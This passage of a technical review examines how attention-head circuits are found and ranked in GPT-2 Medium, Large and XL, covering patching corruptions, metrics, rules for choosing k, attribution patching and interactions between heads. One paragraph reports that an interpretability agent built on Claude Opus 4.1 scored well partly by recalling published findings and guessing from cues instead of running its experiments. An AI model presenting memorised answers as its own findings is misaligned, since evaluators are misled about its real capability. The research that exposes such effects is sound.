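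For IOI in XL, the text reports that attention heads remain in 28 of the 48 layers, but the layer-by-layer table shows 29. The table's head counts add up to 260, or 22% of the model's 1,200 heads. The masked model still preferred the right name on 97.5% of prompts. For gendered pronouns, the table shows 64 heads across 19 layers. Both tables give the number of heads kept in each layer but not which ones, so a proxy's individual heads cannot be checked against them.

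The pruned IOI circuit in GPT-2 XL has no attention in layers 40 and 41, yet heads 40.4 and 41.9 are among the ten that Merullo and colleagues found to have the largest direct effects. The studies used different prompts, and other heads may be able to stand in for these two. A head can also matter in the intact model without being needed in a smaller circuit selected by optimisation. XL has no reference circuit, so we can't tell which set of heads is more accurate.

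The greater-than result is stranger. Attention survives in only four layers (23, 25, 26 and 28), and all 25 heads survive in each. Haider and colleagues interpret this as extreme localisation, with a few specialised layers handling the numerical computation. The layers' position near the middle of XL is plausible, since Hanna and colleagues found the relevant heads in layers 5 to 9 of 12 in Small, and Merullo and colleagues found them in layers 5 to 14 of 24 in Medium.

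It is much harder to believe that all 100 heads matter. In Small, the same method kept nine heads for this task, with no more than three in any layer. In the IOI circuit for XL, no layer kept more than 15 of its 25 heads. In the finer masks, the surviving heads in the IOI circuit kept about 60% of their internal channels, by a count from the table, while those in the greater-than circuit kept 97%. The optimisation seems to have switched off whole layers of attention and then barely pruned inside the four that remained.

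The fit to the original model also suggests that more pruning was possible. Haider and colleagues measure the gap between the pruned model's predictions and the original's by KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. For greater-than it was 0.0047 in XL, about a tenth of the 0.048 in Small. The penalty was probably too weak or poorly balanced for this run, since the researchers chose its strength for each task and model from a few preliminary trials. They checked that the method gives consistent results from five random starting points, but only on IOI in a Llama model. Repeating that check on greater-than in XL, with stronger penalties as well, would show whether the four full layers persist. The result supports the claim that attention in these four layers is enough to keep most of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that each of the 100 heads contributes or that no other layers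 could do the same.

### Why full accounts are scarce

One reason is the number of possible connections. An earlier head can affect a later one through its query, its key or its value, which gives three possible connections for each pair of heads in different layers. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. With L layers and H heads per layer, the count is:

3 × H² × L(L − 1)/2

| Model | Head pairs per pair of layers (H²) | Pairs of layers | Possible connections |
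|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12² = 144 | 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 | 3 × 144 × 66 = 28,512 |
| Medium | 16² = 256 | 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 | 3 × 256 × 276 = 211,968 |
| Large | 20² = 400 | 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 | 3 × 400 × 630 = 756,000 |
| XL | 25² = 625 | 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 | 3 × 625 × 1,128 = 2,115,000 |

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives the same figure for Small; the other three totals are calculated from the models' dimensions. XL has about eight times as many heads as Small but 74 times as many possible connections, excluding those that involve MLPs.

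The search doesn't have to test every connection between heads. Three sweeps like those in Medium would require 3 × 1,200 = 3,600 head measurements in XL, each averaged over many prompts. This is feasible but leaves out every route into a head that the researcher did not choose as a receiver. The model's weights can help narrow the choice. Richard Wang, who is not one of the IOI researchers, scores how well the directions one head writes to match those another head reads from. He found 1,051 unusually strong connections among the 28,512 possible in Small. He has mapped Medium and Large in the same way, but not XL. These maps show which heads could communicate easily, but finding out which ones do so on a given task takes further experiments.

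Someone then has to work out what the heads do, which Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* as slow, repetitive work that has usually needed several researchers. To test whether an AI agent could do the labelling, they collected six published circuits with labelled roles. Three are in GPT-2 Small and two are in models from other families. The only one in a larger GPT-2 is the Colored Objects circuit in Medium, which they count as 27 heads, one fewer than the overlap figures imply. The six circuits are not a complete survey, but the selection suggests that few labelled circuits were available.

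Their agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in a circuit and ran its own experiments on each one, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model then judged whether the agent's descriptions of the components matched their published roles. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go.

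Good agreement may also have come from memorisation or guessing rather than the experiments. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised published findings on at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial cues. The risk is obvious for a circuit as widely discussed as IOI in GPT-2 Small, because a model can repeat that name movers copy the indirect object without learning anything from the heads it is examining. A high score on that circuit would then be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in XL, where it has no comparable account to draw on.

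Published roles can be wrong or incomplete too. In one of the non-GPT-2 circuits, a supposed previous token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of ordinary text examples. Haklay and colleagues propose testing descriptions by checking whether components described as having the same function can replace one another. This test would not require a published answer to compare against.

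The lack of published circuits for the larger models also affects which models researchers choose. Andersen and colleagues used only Small to test whether pruning alone could find circuits, because its circuits are well studied. Haider and colleagues compared their method with three others in Small, but reported XL results in an appendix without those comparisons. A new method is easier to assess where earlier results exist, so researchers keep adding to the evidence on Small, while their tests on the larger models show only that the method runs.

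The table below sets out the accounts described here. Others may exist, especially for tasks outside this small group.

| Model | Task | Method | Roles labelled? | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | IOI | Preliminary search for direct effects on the logits (Wang and colleagues) | No | None reported |
| Medium | IOI | Path patching in three stages (Merullo and colleagues) | Yes, for most of the roles in Small | Attention and copying checks; no test of the circuit alone |
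| Medium | Colored Objects | Path patching in three stages (Merullo and colleagues) | Yes | Blocked attention and the repair experiment; no test of the circuit alone |
| Medium | Greater-than, capital cities | Path patching, including MLPs (Merullo and colleagues) | Partly | No test of the circuit alone |
| Large | IOI, Colored Objects | Path patching to the logits only (Merullo and colleagues) | Five shared movers | Role checks on individual heads |
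| Large | IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns, induction, docstring | Automated path patching, with and without pruning first (Andersen and colleagues) | No | Faithfulness, from 54% to 93% |
| XL | IOI, Colored Objects | Path patching to the logits only (Merullo and colleagues) | Five of the ten IOI heads | Role checks on individual heads |
| XL | IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns | Node pruning (Haider and colleagues) | No | Accuracy of 95% to 98%, and closeness to the full model's predictions |

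## Building a proxy circuit: ranking heads and choosing k

A researcher who needs a circuit in GPT-2 Large or XL can rank the heads by activation patching and keep the top k. The ranking should rest on an intervention, because a head's attention pattern can be misleading. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that removing the five heads in Pythia 1B whose attention most favoured the indirect object raised the model's accuracy on IOI by 7 percentage points. Patching avoids relying on attention patterns, but it involves several choices, each of which can change which heads rank in the top k.

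### Checking that the model does the task

A head's normalised patching effect is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that patching it closes. If the model barely prefers the right name on clean prompts, the gap is small, and the effect is one small number divided by another. So the first step is to measure the model's performance on the prompts that the patching will use. Published accuracies for models of GPT-2 Small's size range from 13% to over 99%, partly because the papers measure different things.

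*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports 94.8% accuracy on 300 sentences, with a mean logit difference of 2.94. The paper counts a positive logit difference as a correct prediction, so "accuracy" probably means the share of sentences on which the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one. The results for pruned models fit this reading, because accuracy was about 48%, roughly chance for two names, when pruning brought the logit difference close to zero.

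Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report 79.7% accuracy (239 of 300 prompts). They let the model continue each sentence with its most likely tokens and required the first word to be the right name. This is a harder test, since "Mary" has to be more likely than every other word, not just "John". The failures were also concentrated in the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed 42 of these but only 19 of the other 255, so its accuracy on the rest was 92.5%.

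Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that an internal feature for cryptographic keys was disrupting the task. But when they removed that feature, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simpler possibility is that the model predicts "the" after "gave the keys to", which this scoring counts as a failure even if "Mary" still scores higher than "John".

The lowest figures come from Xu, who used 500 prompts. The right name outscored the wrong one on 57% of them and was the model's top prediction on only 13%. The 57% is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found on very similar sentences. GPT-2 may have split some of Xu's words into several tokens, because Xu chose words that are single tokens for three other models. Xu may also have used a different model. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), labels its GPT-2 "GPT-2 124M (Karpathy)", which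 suggests a retrained copy based on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's public code, not OpenAI's released weights. If Xu used the same copy, the 57% doesn't measure the performance of OpenAI's model, but the label is the only evidence that Xu did.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | Right name outscores wrong name | 99.3% |
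| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | 300; 15 templates, 28 names, 14 objects | Probably the same | 94.8% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300; 4 templates, 29 names, 8 objects | First word generated is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500; 1 template, 42 names, 6 objects | Right name outscores wrong name | 57% |
| Xu | The same 500 | Right name is the top prediction | 13% |

A study should report both how often the right name outscores the wrong one and how often it is the top prediction, because the two rates can differ widely. In OLMoE, another model Xu tested, they were 99.6% and 58.6%. If the patching metric is logit difference, the first rate is the one that matters. Breaking the results down by object and template would also expose problems like the one with "the keys".

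The prompts should include each pair of names in both roles, so that averaging over them cancels any bias toward one name. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 Small has a bias of about 1 logit toward "John" over "Mary", a third of the typical logit difference.

### Name swaps and Gaussian noise

Zhang and Nanda ran the main experiment on how these choices affect the result. They patched clean head outputs into corrupted runs of GPT-2 Small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They corrupted the second mention of the subject in two ways. In some runs they swapped the name, as in the Mary and John prompts, which they call symmetric token replacement. In others they added Gaussian noise to the token's input vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors.

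Each corruption was combined with three metrics: the logit difference, the probability of the right name, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the clean run.

| Corruption | Metric | Detected as helping | Detected as hurting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
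| Name swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the published 26-head circuit, and 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in every row. Corrupting the prompt with noise also identified 3.0, a duplicate token head that the name swap missed. But with two of the three metrics, the noise method missed the name mover 9.9 and put 0.10 among the harmful heads, although Wang and colleagues found evidence that 0.10 helps.

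Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. The name swap preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, whereas noise made the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 to 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' contribution recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it explains why patching one clean activation into a noised run can give odd results.

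The two corruptions differed more on greater-than, where the model has to supply a year later than the starting one. The token replacement changed the starting year's last two digits to 01. With logit difference as the metric, the helpful heads were:

- **Token replacement:** 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4.
- **Noise:** 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1 and 10.4.

Patching with noise also detected three apparently harmful heads (6.1, 8.6 and 9.5), so both methods detected three of the ten heads found by either. Zhang and Nanda describe the sets as mostly disjoint, which is slightly overstated for this metric, but the differences still matter for a proxy. Earlier work on this task had identified 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 using more elaborate methods. Patching with noise missed 8.11 with all three metrics, and a five-head proxy built from its results would contain 0.9 and 8.10 in place of 6.9 and 8.11.

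Noise doesn't consistently exaggerate or understate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Their experiments on Large and XL patched only MLPs, so their evidence on ranking heads in the GPT-2 family comes entirely from Small. They recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens.

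### Which words to corrupt

The choice of which words to corrupt matters at least as much as the type of corruption. In a second IOI experiment, Zhang and Nanda left the second mention of the subject alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. Using logit difference, they detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and both negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), but no other heads. When they corrupted the second mention instead, they had detected only one name mover, along with three S-inhibition heads and an induction head.

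The two experiments trace different information. Swapping the second mention changes which name is the answer and where that name appears in the sentence. Replacing the first two names changes the names but keeps their positions fixed, so it picks out the heads that copy names to the output. Each experiment produces a reasonable top-k list, but the two lists share only three heads and together contain nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

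*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar result. It patched each head of GPT-2 Small at the last token. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 ranked highest, and 10.7 had a negative effect. Its prompt pairs must have differed in the early names, because patching at the indirect object's position had an effect, and it couldn't have if the prompts were identical up to that point. The paper says this method recovers the known circuit in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. That speed is attractive, but these four heads are only the most visible part of the circuit.

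For a larger model, it is best to run at least two corruptions and report each list of heads separately. Averaging them would hide the difference and could drop a head that matters a great deal for one kind of information but does nothing for the other.

### Metric, direction and token position

Probability is a poor metric because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's name-swap results, the original right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The cut-off for a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean effect across heads, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it missed the cut-off even though it removed most of the probability.

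Stronger corruption makes negative heads harder to detect by probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They could then detect both negative name movers by logit difference but neither by probability.

KL divergence doesn't have this floor, and it reflects changes in the probability of every word the model might predict. This makes it useful when a task has no single wrong answer to compare with the right one. It is too broad for IOI because a head that raises the scores of all names equally would affect it. Such a head doesn't change the logit difference, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend that metric.

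The advice comes from tests of denoising only, so applying it to noising is an extrapolation. The patching direction matters little with symmetric name swaps but should matter more in the greater-than task, where the corrupted prompt's starting year ends in 01 and almost any continuation is valid. Running both directions doubles the compute and shows which heads' rankings depend on the direction.

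The choice of token positions also limits which heads a ranking can include. Patching a head at every position at once, as Zhang and Nanda did, can detect it wherever it acts, but patching only at the last token excludes heads that act earlier. In the published IOI circuit, nine of the 26 heads act at earlier positions, including all the duplicate token and induction heads. A last-token ranking misses these nine however large k is, so it suits studying how the model produces its answer but not how it detects the repeated name.

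### From raw effects to a ranked list

Suppose a model has 384 heads, as GPT-2 Medium does, with a mean logit difference of 3.0 on clean prompts and −3.0 on corrupted ones. The gap is 6.0. In this invented example, only seven heads have any effect when patched from clean to corrupted:

| Head | Patched logit difference | Effect | Signed rank | Absolute rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.80 | 1.20 / 6 = 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
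| B | −2.10 | 0.90 / 6 = 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −3.72 | −0.72 / 6 = −0.12 | 384 | 3 |
| D | −2.40 | 0.60 / 6 = 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| E | −2.76 | 0.24 / 6 = 0.04 | 4 | 5 |
| F | −3.12 | −0.12 / 6 = −0.02 | 383 | 6 |
| G | −2.94 | 0.06 / 6 = 0.01 | 5 | 7 |

It is safer to average the logit differences over all prompts before dividing by the gap, because dividing prompt by prompt lets a few prompts with a tiny gap dominate the average.

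With k = 3, a signed ranking gives A, B and D, while an absolute ranking gives A, B and C. Head C pushes against the right answer, so it comes last in the signed ranking but third in the absolute one. A signed ranking suits a study of what produces the right answer, while an absolute ranking is better for studying everything that influences the choice, though its top k then mixes heads that help with heads that hurt. Either way, the sign should appear next to each head.

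The sign of a head's patching score can itself be informative. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched heads in Gemma-4-26B, which handles both images and text, on a task with two competing ways to match items. Two heads had scores far from the rest, with opposite signs. One supported matching by object and the other matching by relation, so a signed ranking with a small k would have selected only one of them.

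Other rules for choosing k give different lists from the same numbers. Cutting the absolute ranking at its largest drop, from 0.10 to 0.04, leaves four heads (A to D). Zhang and Nanda's rule keeps five (A to E), since the mean effect over all 384 heads is about 0.001 and the standard deviation about 0.015, which puts the cut-offs at roughly 0.031 and −0.030. Readers can't tell why a proxy has three heads or five unless the rule is stated.

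### How many heads to keep

**Fixed number.** Keeping the same number of heads, k, in every model is the simplest rule and makes lists easy to compare, but k is a different share of each model's heads. Twenty heads are 14% of the heads in GPT-2 Small and less than 2% of those in XL. The table gives this share and the number of heads that other rules would keep, all calculated from the models' head counts.

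| Model | Heads | k = 20 as a share | Heads in the top 2% | Heads in the top 14% | Heads beyond 2 SD if effects were normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 144 | 13.9% | 3 | 20 | 7 |
| Medium | 384 | 5.2% | 8 | 53 | 17 |
| Large | 720 | 2.8% | 14 | 100 | 33 |
| XL | 1,200 | 1.7% | 24 | 167 | 55 |

Keeping a fixed share of heads instead assumes that circuit size grows in proportion to the number of heads, which is doubtful. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the sets of induction heads had 3 to 11 members in models with 128 to 384 heads, and set size had no clear relation to the total number of heads.

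A threshold set in standard deviations adapts to the spread of the effects, but it nearly always selects some heads. If the effects were normally distributed noise, about 4.6% of heads would still fall more than two standard deviations from the mean. That would be seven heads in Small, the same number that Zhang and Nanda detected with name swaps and logit difference. Their result is credible because all seven are in the published circuit. In XL, 55 heads could pass the same test by chance, and no reference circuit exists to check them against. Real effects usually include a few large outliers, which inflate the standard deviation and can hide heads with moderate effects.

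With the **elbow method**, the researcher sorts the effects from largest to smallest and cuts where the curve bends from steep to flat. The data sets the cutoff, but there may be no clear bend, and a bend does not prove that the heads beyond it are unnecessary. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem. Their task tells the model which objects are in seven boxes, lists changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asks what a box contains. They used path patching in Gemma-2-2B to find four successive groups of heads and cut each group at its elbow.

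For objects that a "put" instruction had added, the elbows gave groups of 14, 2, 10 and 7 heads. When Tang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average, these 33 heads did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. They therefore added heads to each group one at a time until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy. The final groups had 16, 4, 12 and 9 heads, 41 in total, so the elbows had left out about a fifth of the heads needed to reach the target.

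For objects in the original description of the boxes, the same elbow rule selected 50 heads, and the resulting circuit outperformed the full model. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the circuit excluding heads that suppress the answer. The rule therefore made the circuit too strong here, after making it too weak on a closely related question in the same model.

**Faithfulness target.** Tang and colleagues' repair, adding heads in ranked order until the set reaches a chosen share of the model's performance, can also serve as a rule on its own. It is the only one of the four rules that bases k on the heads' combined effect. It takes more compute because every candidate set needs its own runs, and the result depends on the target and the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* searched GPT-2 Small for the smallest set of heads that would reach a given effect when exchanged together at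 the last token. Three heads, all S-inhibition heads, were enough for 0.9. For 0.95, the smallest set it found had four.

The number of heads needed also varies between models with the same design. The paper tested five other models of GPT-2 Small's size, trained from different random seeds, and two heads were enough to reach 0.9 in each. These counts are low because every other head keeps running during patching, which makes the test much easier than ablating everything outside the set. A target of "90%" is therefore meaningless without a specified test.

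If a researcher adds heads until a set reaches 90% faithfulness, the 90% shows only that the search met its stopping rule. The score worth reporting is one measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how hints in a prompt change a model's answers, did this in Gemma-2-2B by selecting heads on one group of 20 cases and testing them on the next 20.

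Tang and colleagues also ranked and tested heads only on examples where the model's first prediction was right. This makes sense for finding what produces correct answers, but Gemma-2-2B's first prediction was right on only 60% to 70% of prompts, so the circuit's 90% is a share of the model's performance on only those prompts.

No rule for choosing k is best for every purpose. For an untested model, it is reasonable to fix the rule before looking at the ranking, then report results for several values of k, such as 10, 20 and 50, to check whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff.

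### Attribution patching as a shortcut

Instead of running the model once for every head, attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how fast the metric would change if each internal number moved slightly. For a given head:

estimated change in metric = Σ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is each number in the head's output, m is the metric, and the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the corrupted run. The first factor is how much the patch would change each number, and the second is how strongly the metric responds to a small change in it. Dividing the total by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised effect, as before.

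The calculation needs two forward runs and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two more forward runs. Nanda estimates that it would be 30,000 times faster than ordinary patching in XL, assuming a separate patch for every head at each of 100 token positions. If ordinary patching instead covers all positions of a head at once, it needs 1,200 runs per prompt, and the calculation is about 300 times faster because it takes the equivalent of four. For 500 prompts, that reduces the total from 600,000 runs to the equivalent of about 2,000.

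The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly from the corrupted value to the clean one. Suppose a single number a moves from 0 to 1 and the metric is 4a². The slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but the real patch changes the metric by 4. If the metric is 8a − 4a² instead, the slope at 0 is 8, so the estimate is twice the true change of 4. An underestimate could remove an important head from the list, and an overestimate could put a minor one near the top.

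A linear approximation is more likely to hold for small changes. According to Nanda, it is decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for the whole residual stream. It varies each activation while holding everything else fixed, so it is also badly suited to studying how several heads work together.

He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking the highest-scoring candidates with real patches. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two-stage procedure. False positives do little harm because the second stage removes them, but a head that the first stage misses is never tested. The shortlist should therefore be much longer than the final k. To choose 20 heads in XL, a researcher could patch the 200 with the largest estimates, plus a random sample of the rest to see how many the estimates missed.

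### Published uses

No confirmed published study ranks heads in GPT-2 Medium, Large or XL by plain activation patching and treats the top k as the circuit. Such studies may exist, but the closest documented case uses path patching.

Merullo and colleagues used the percentage change in logit difference to select the top 2% of heads in Medium and ten each in Large and XL. They describe the work on the two larger models as preliminary and don't present either set of ten as a complete circuit. They also acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for whether a component belongs to a circuit.

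Outside these models, methods for choosing heads vary. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) ranks heads by the absolute size of their path-patching effects, then goes down the list, keeping each head that improves the circuit's accuracy, until the circuit performs about as well as the full model. According to the paper, this can omit heads like the negative name movers, since a head that lowers the model's confidence will rarely improve accuracy. Ranking by absolute effect puts such heads at the top of the list, but the accuracy test then discards them.

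Recent studies of newer models use a small, fixed number of heads. *Matching Object or Relation?* took the top three heads in Gemma-4-26B and a larger related model, and found that removing them hurt performance on a set of visual puzzles more than removing three random heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* refers to the top eight patched heads in several model families, and its results show why a random comparison is necessary. In Gemma-2-2B, patching three early heads that read the hint reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the hint had changed, while patching three random heads from the same band of layers reversed 10.

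## What single-head rankings miss and wrongly include

A head's patching effect depends on the state of every other head in the run, so the k heads with the largest effects may not work as a circuit. A ranking can leave out heads that matter a great deal in combination and fill its top places with heads that all carry the same signal.

### Two heads in numbers

Suppose that two heads, A and B, fully determine an answer. The logit difference is 4 when both have their clean outputs and 0 when both have corrupted ones. The first two columns put numbers on Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits, and the third shows heads that don't interact:

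| | Either head suffices | Both heads needed | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only one clean | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising A | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Effect of denoising A | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Noising minus denoising | −4 | 4 | 0 |

If either head is enough on its own, a ranking by noising would put both below a head with an effect of 0.1. A ranking by denoising would do the same if the model needs both. Adding up single-head effects doesn't help. The two noising effects sum to 0 when either head is enough and to 8 when both are needed, but corrupting both heads together has an effect of 4 in each case.

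### Pure effects and interactions

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* generalises the last row of that table. For any head:

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

The pure effect is what denoising measures. The interaction is the difference it makes that the rest of the run is clean too. With Y as the logit difference:

interaction = Y(all clean) − Y(only the head clean) − Y(all but the head clean) + Y(none clean)

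"Pure" doesn't mean "true". In the toy case where the model needs both heads, each has a pure effect of zero.

The size of the interaction depends on how much changing the prompt changes the head's output, how much it changes the signals that bypass the head, and how nonlinear the later computation is. If any of these is zero, so is the interaction. Very similar prompts therefore give small interactions. Interactions are also small in many of the transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. They were negligible throughout 99 of 129 such transformers, so success on these models is weak evidence that a method works on GPT-2.

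For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the paper used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pairing an ordinary IOI sentence with one from the same template that has three unrelated names. The table shows ten of the 26 published heads, with effects in logits and ranks among the model's 144 heads. Positive effects favour the right name.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
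| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
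| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

The name mover 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head but ranks only 12th by noising, because the rest of the clean run makes up for most of its loss. The paper emphasises 9.9, but 9.6 falls much further, to 142nd, because corrupting it alone raised the logit difference. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, and between 15th and 128th by noising.

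Ranking by pure effect corrects these errors but introduces others. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is by pure effect. The paper attributes this to the corrupted sentence, whose three unrelated names give these heads no repetition to detect. The metric probably adds to the problem because it still compares "Mary" with "John", although neither name appears in the corrupted sentence. Restoring a head that steers the name movers can only redirect them among unrelated names, which should barely affect that comparison.

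The paper also tried a symmetric name swap. Interactions nearly vanished, and even noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26. Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 with a name swap, but they changed only the second mention of the subject. If the newer paper exchanged the two names throughout the sentence, the repeated name would have stayed in the same position, and the induction heads would have had little to transmit.

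By a count from the paper's full table, the top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the 26 published heads, and the top 26 by pure effect include 14. The top 10 heads on each list are all published, but the two top 10s share only four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.10 and 10.0). Together, the top-26 lists include 23 of the published heads. The other three (10.7, 11.2 and 11.10) have negative effects in both directions. Running both directions therefore takes little compute and finds most of the published heads that either one misses, though the combined list also contains at least 12 heads from outside the circuit.

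The two directions disagree more in larger models. For IOI with three-name prompts, the rank correlation between them across all heads fell from 0.51 in GPT-2 Small to 0.15 in Medium. For greater-than, it fell from 0.51 in Small to 0.10 in XL. Most heads in a large model probably have effects close to zero, and their order is largely noise, so the tops of the two rankings may agree better than these figures suggest.

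Even in GPT-2 Small, the heads' effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its average.

### Every combination of ten heads

Noising and denoising test a head in only two settings, with everything else clean or everything else corrupted. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested the settings in between for ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They mean-ablated every subset of the ten (2^10 = 1,024 subsets) and left the other 134 heads running normally. This gives each head's contribution under all 512 on/off combinations of the other nine.

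The table shows how much restoring a head changes the logit difference when the other nine heads are off, and in the least and most favourable combinations. The last column sums the components that the paper lists.

| Head | Role | Other nine off | Least favourable | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
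| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect when patched alone but add about half a logit when patched together with the right other heads. This fits the published circuit, in which name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads to favor "Mary". Single-head patching misses head 10.0 only if heads are ranked by signed effect, although Aghilar and colleagues also describe this head as nearly invisible to the method. Its effect of −0.24 is slightly larger in magnitude than the 0.22 of the S-inhibition head 7.3.

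The most favourable of 512 results is a generous summary, and some of it may be due to noise. The paper also equates its single-head score with the usual activation-patching score, but its equations show that the score restores one head while the other nine are off, whereas a normal ablation sweep removes one head while the others are on.

Aghilar and colleagues also measured how pairs of heads work together. Cooperation was strongest between the induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate token head 3.0 and head 5.5 were substitutes and showed no sign of cooperation in any combination, as expected of two heads that both detect the repeated name.

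Testing every set of heads soon becomes impractical, since twenty heads form about a million possible sets. The same growth limits exact searches for the smallest sufficient set, even in GPT-2 Small.

Interactions also occur between large groups of heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating the 26 published heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, because ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. They push towards the wrong name once the circuit has been ablated, and ablating them then raised the logit difference by 1.08. A head therefore can't be classed as helpful or harmful without specifying which other heads are running.

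### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A search for backups becomes affordable if the researcher already knows which heads to remove. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a known set of primary heads and look for others whose importance grows without them. For each candidate head, the method has three steps:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure the change in output.
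2. Ablate the primary heads, then the candidate as well, and measure the change that the candidate adds.
3. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 2.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run. This measure doesn't require a right answer. The method takes two runs per candidate head, or about 2,400 runs per prompt for XL's 1,200 heads.

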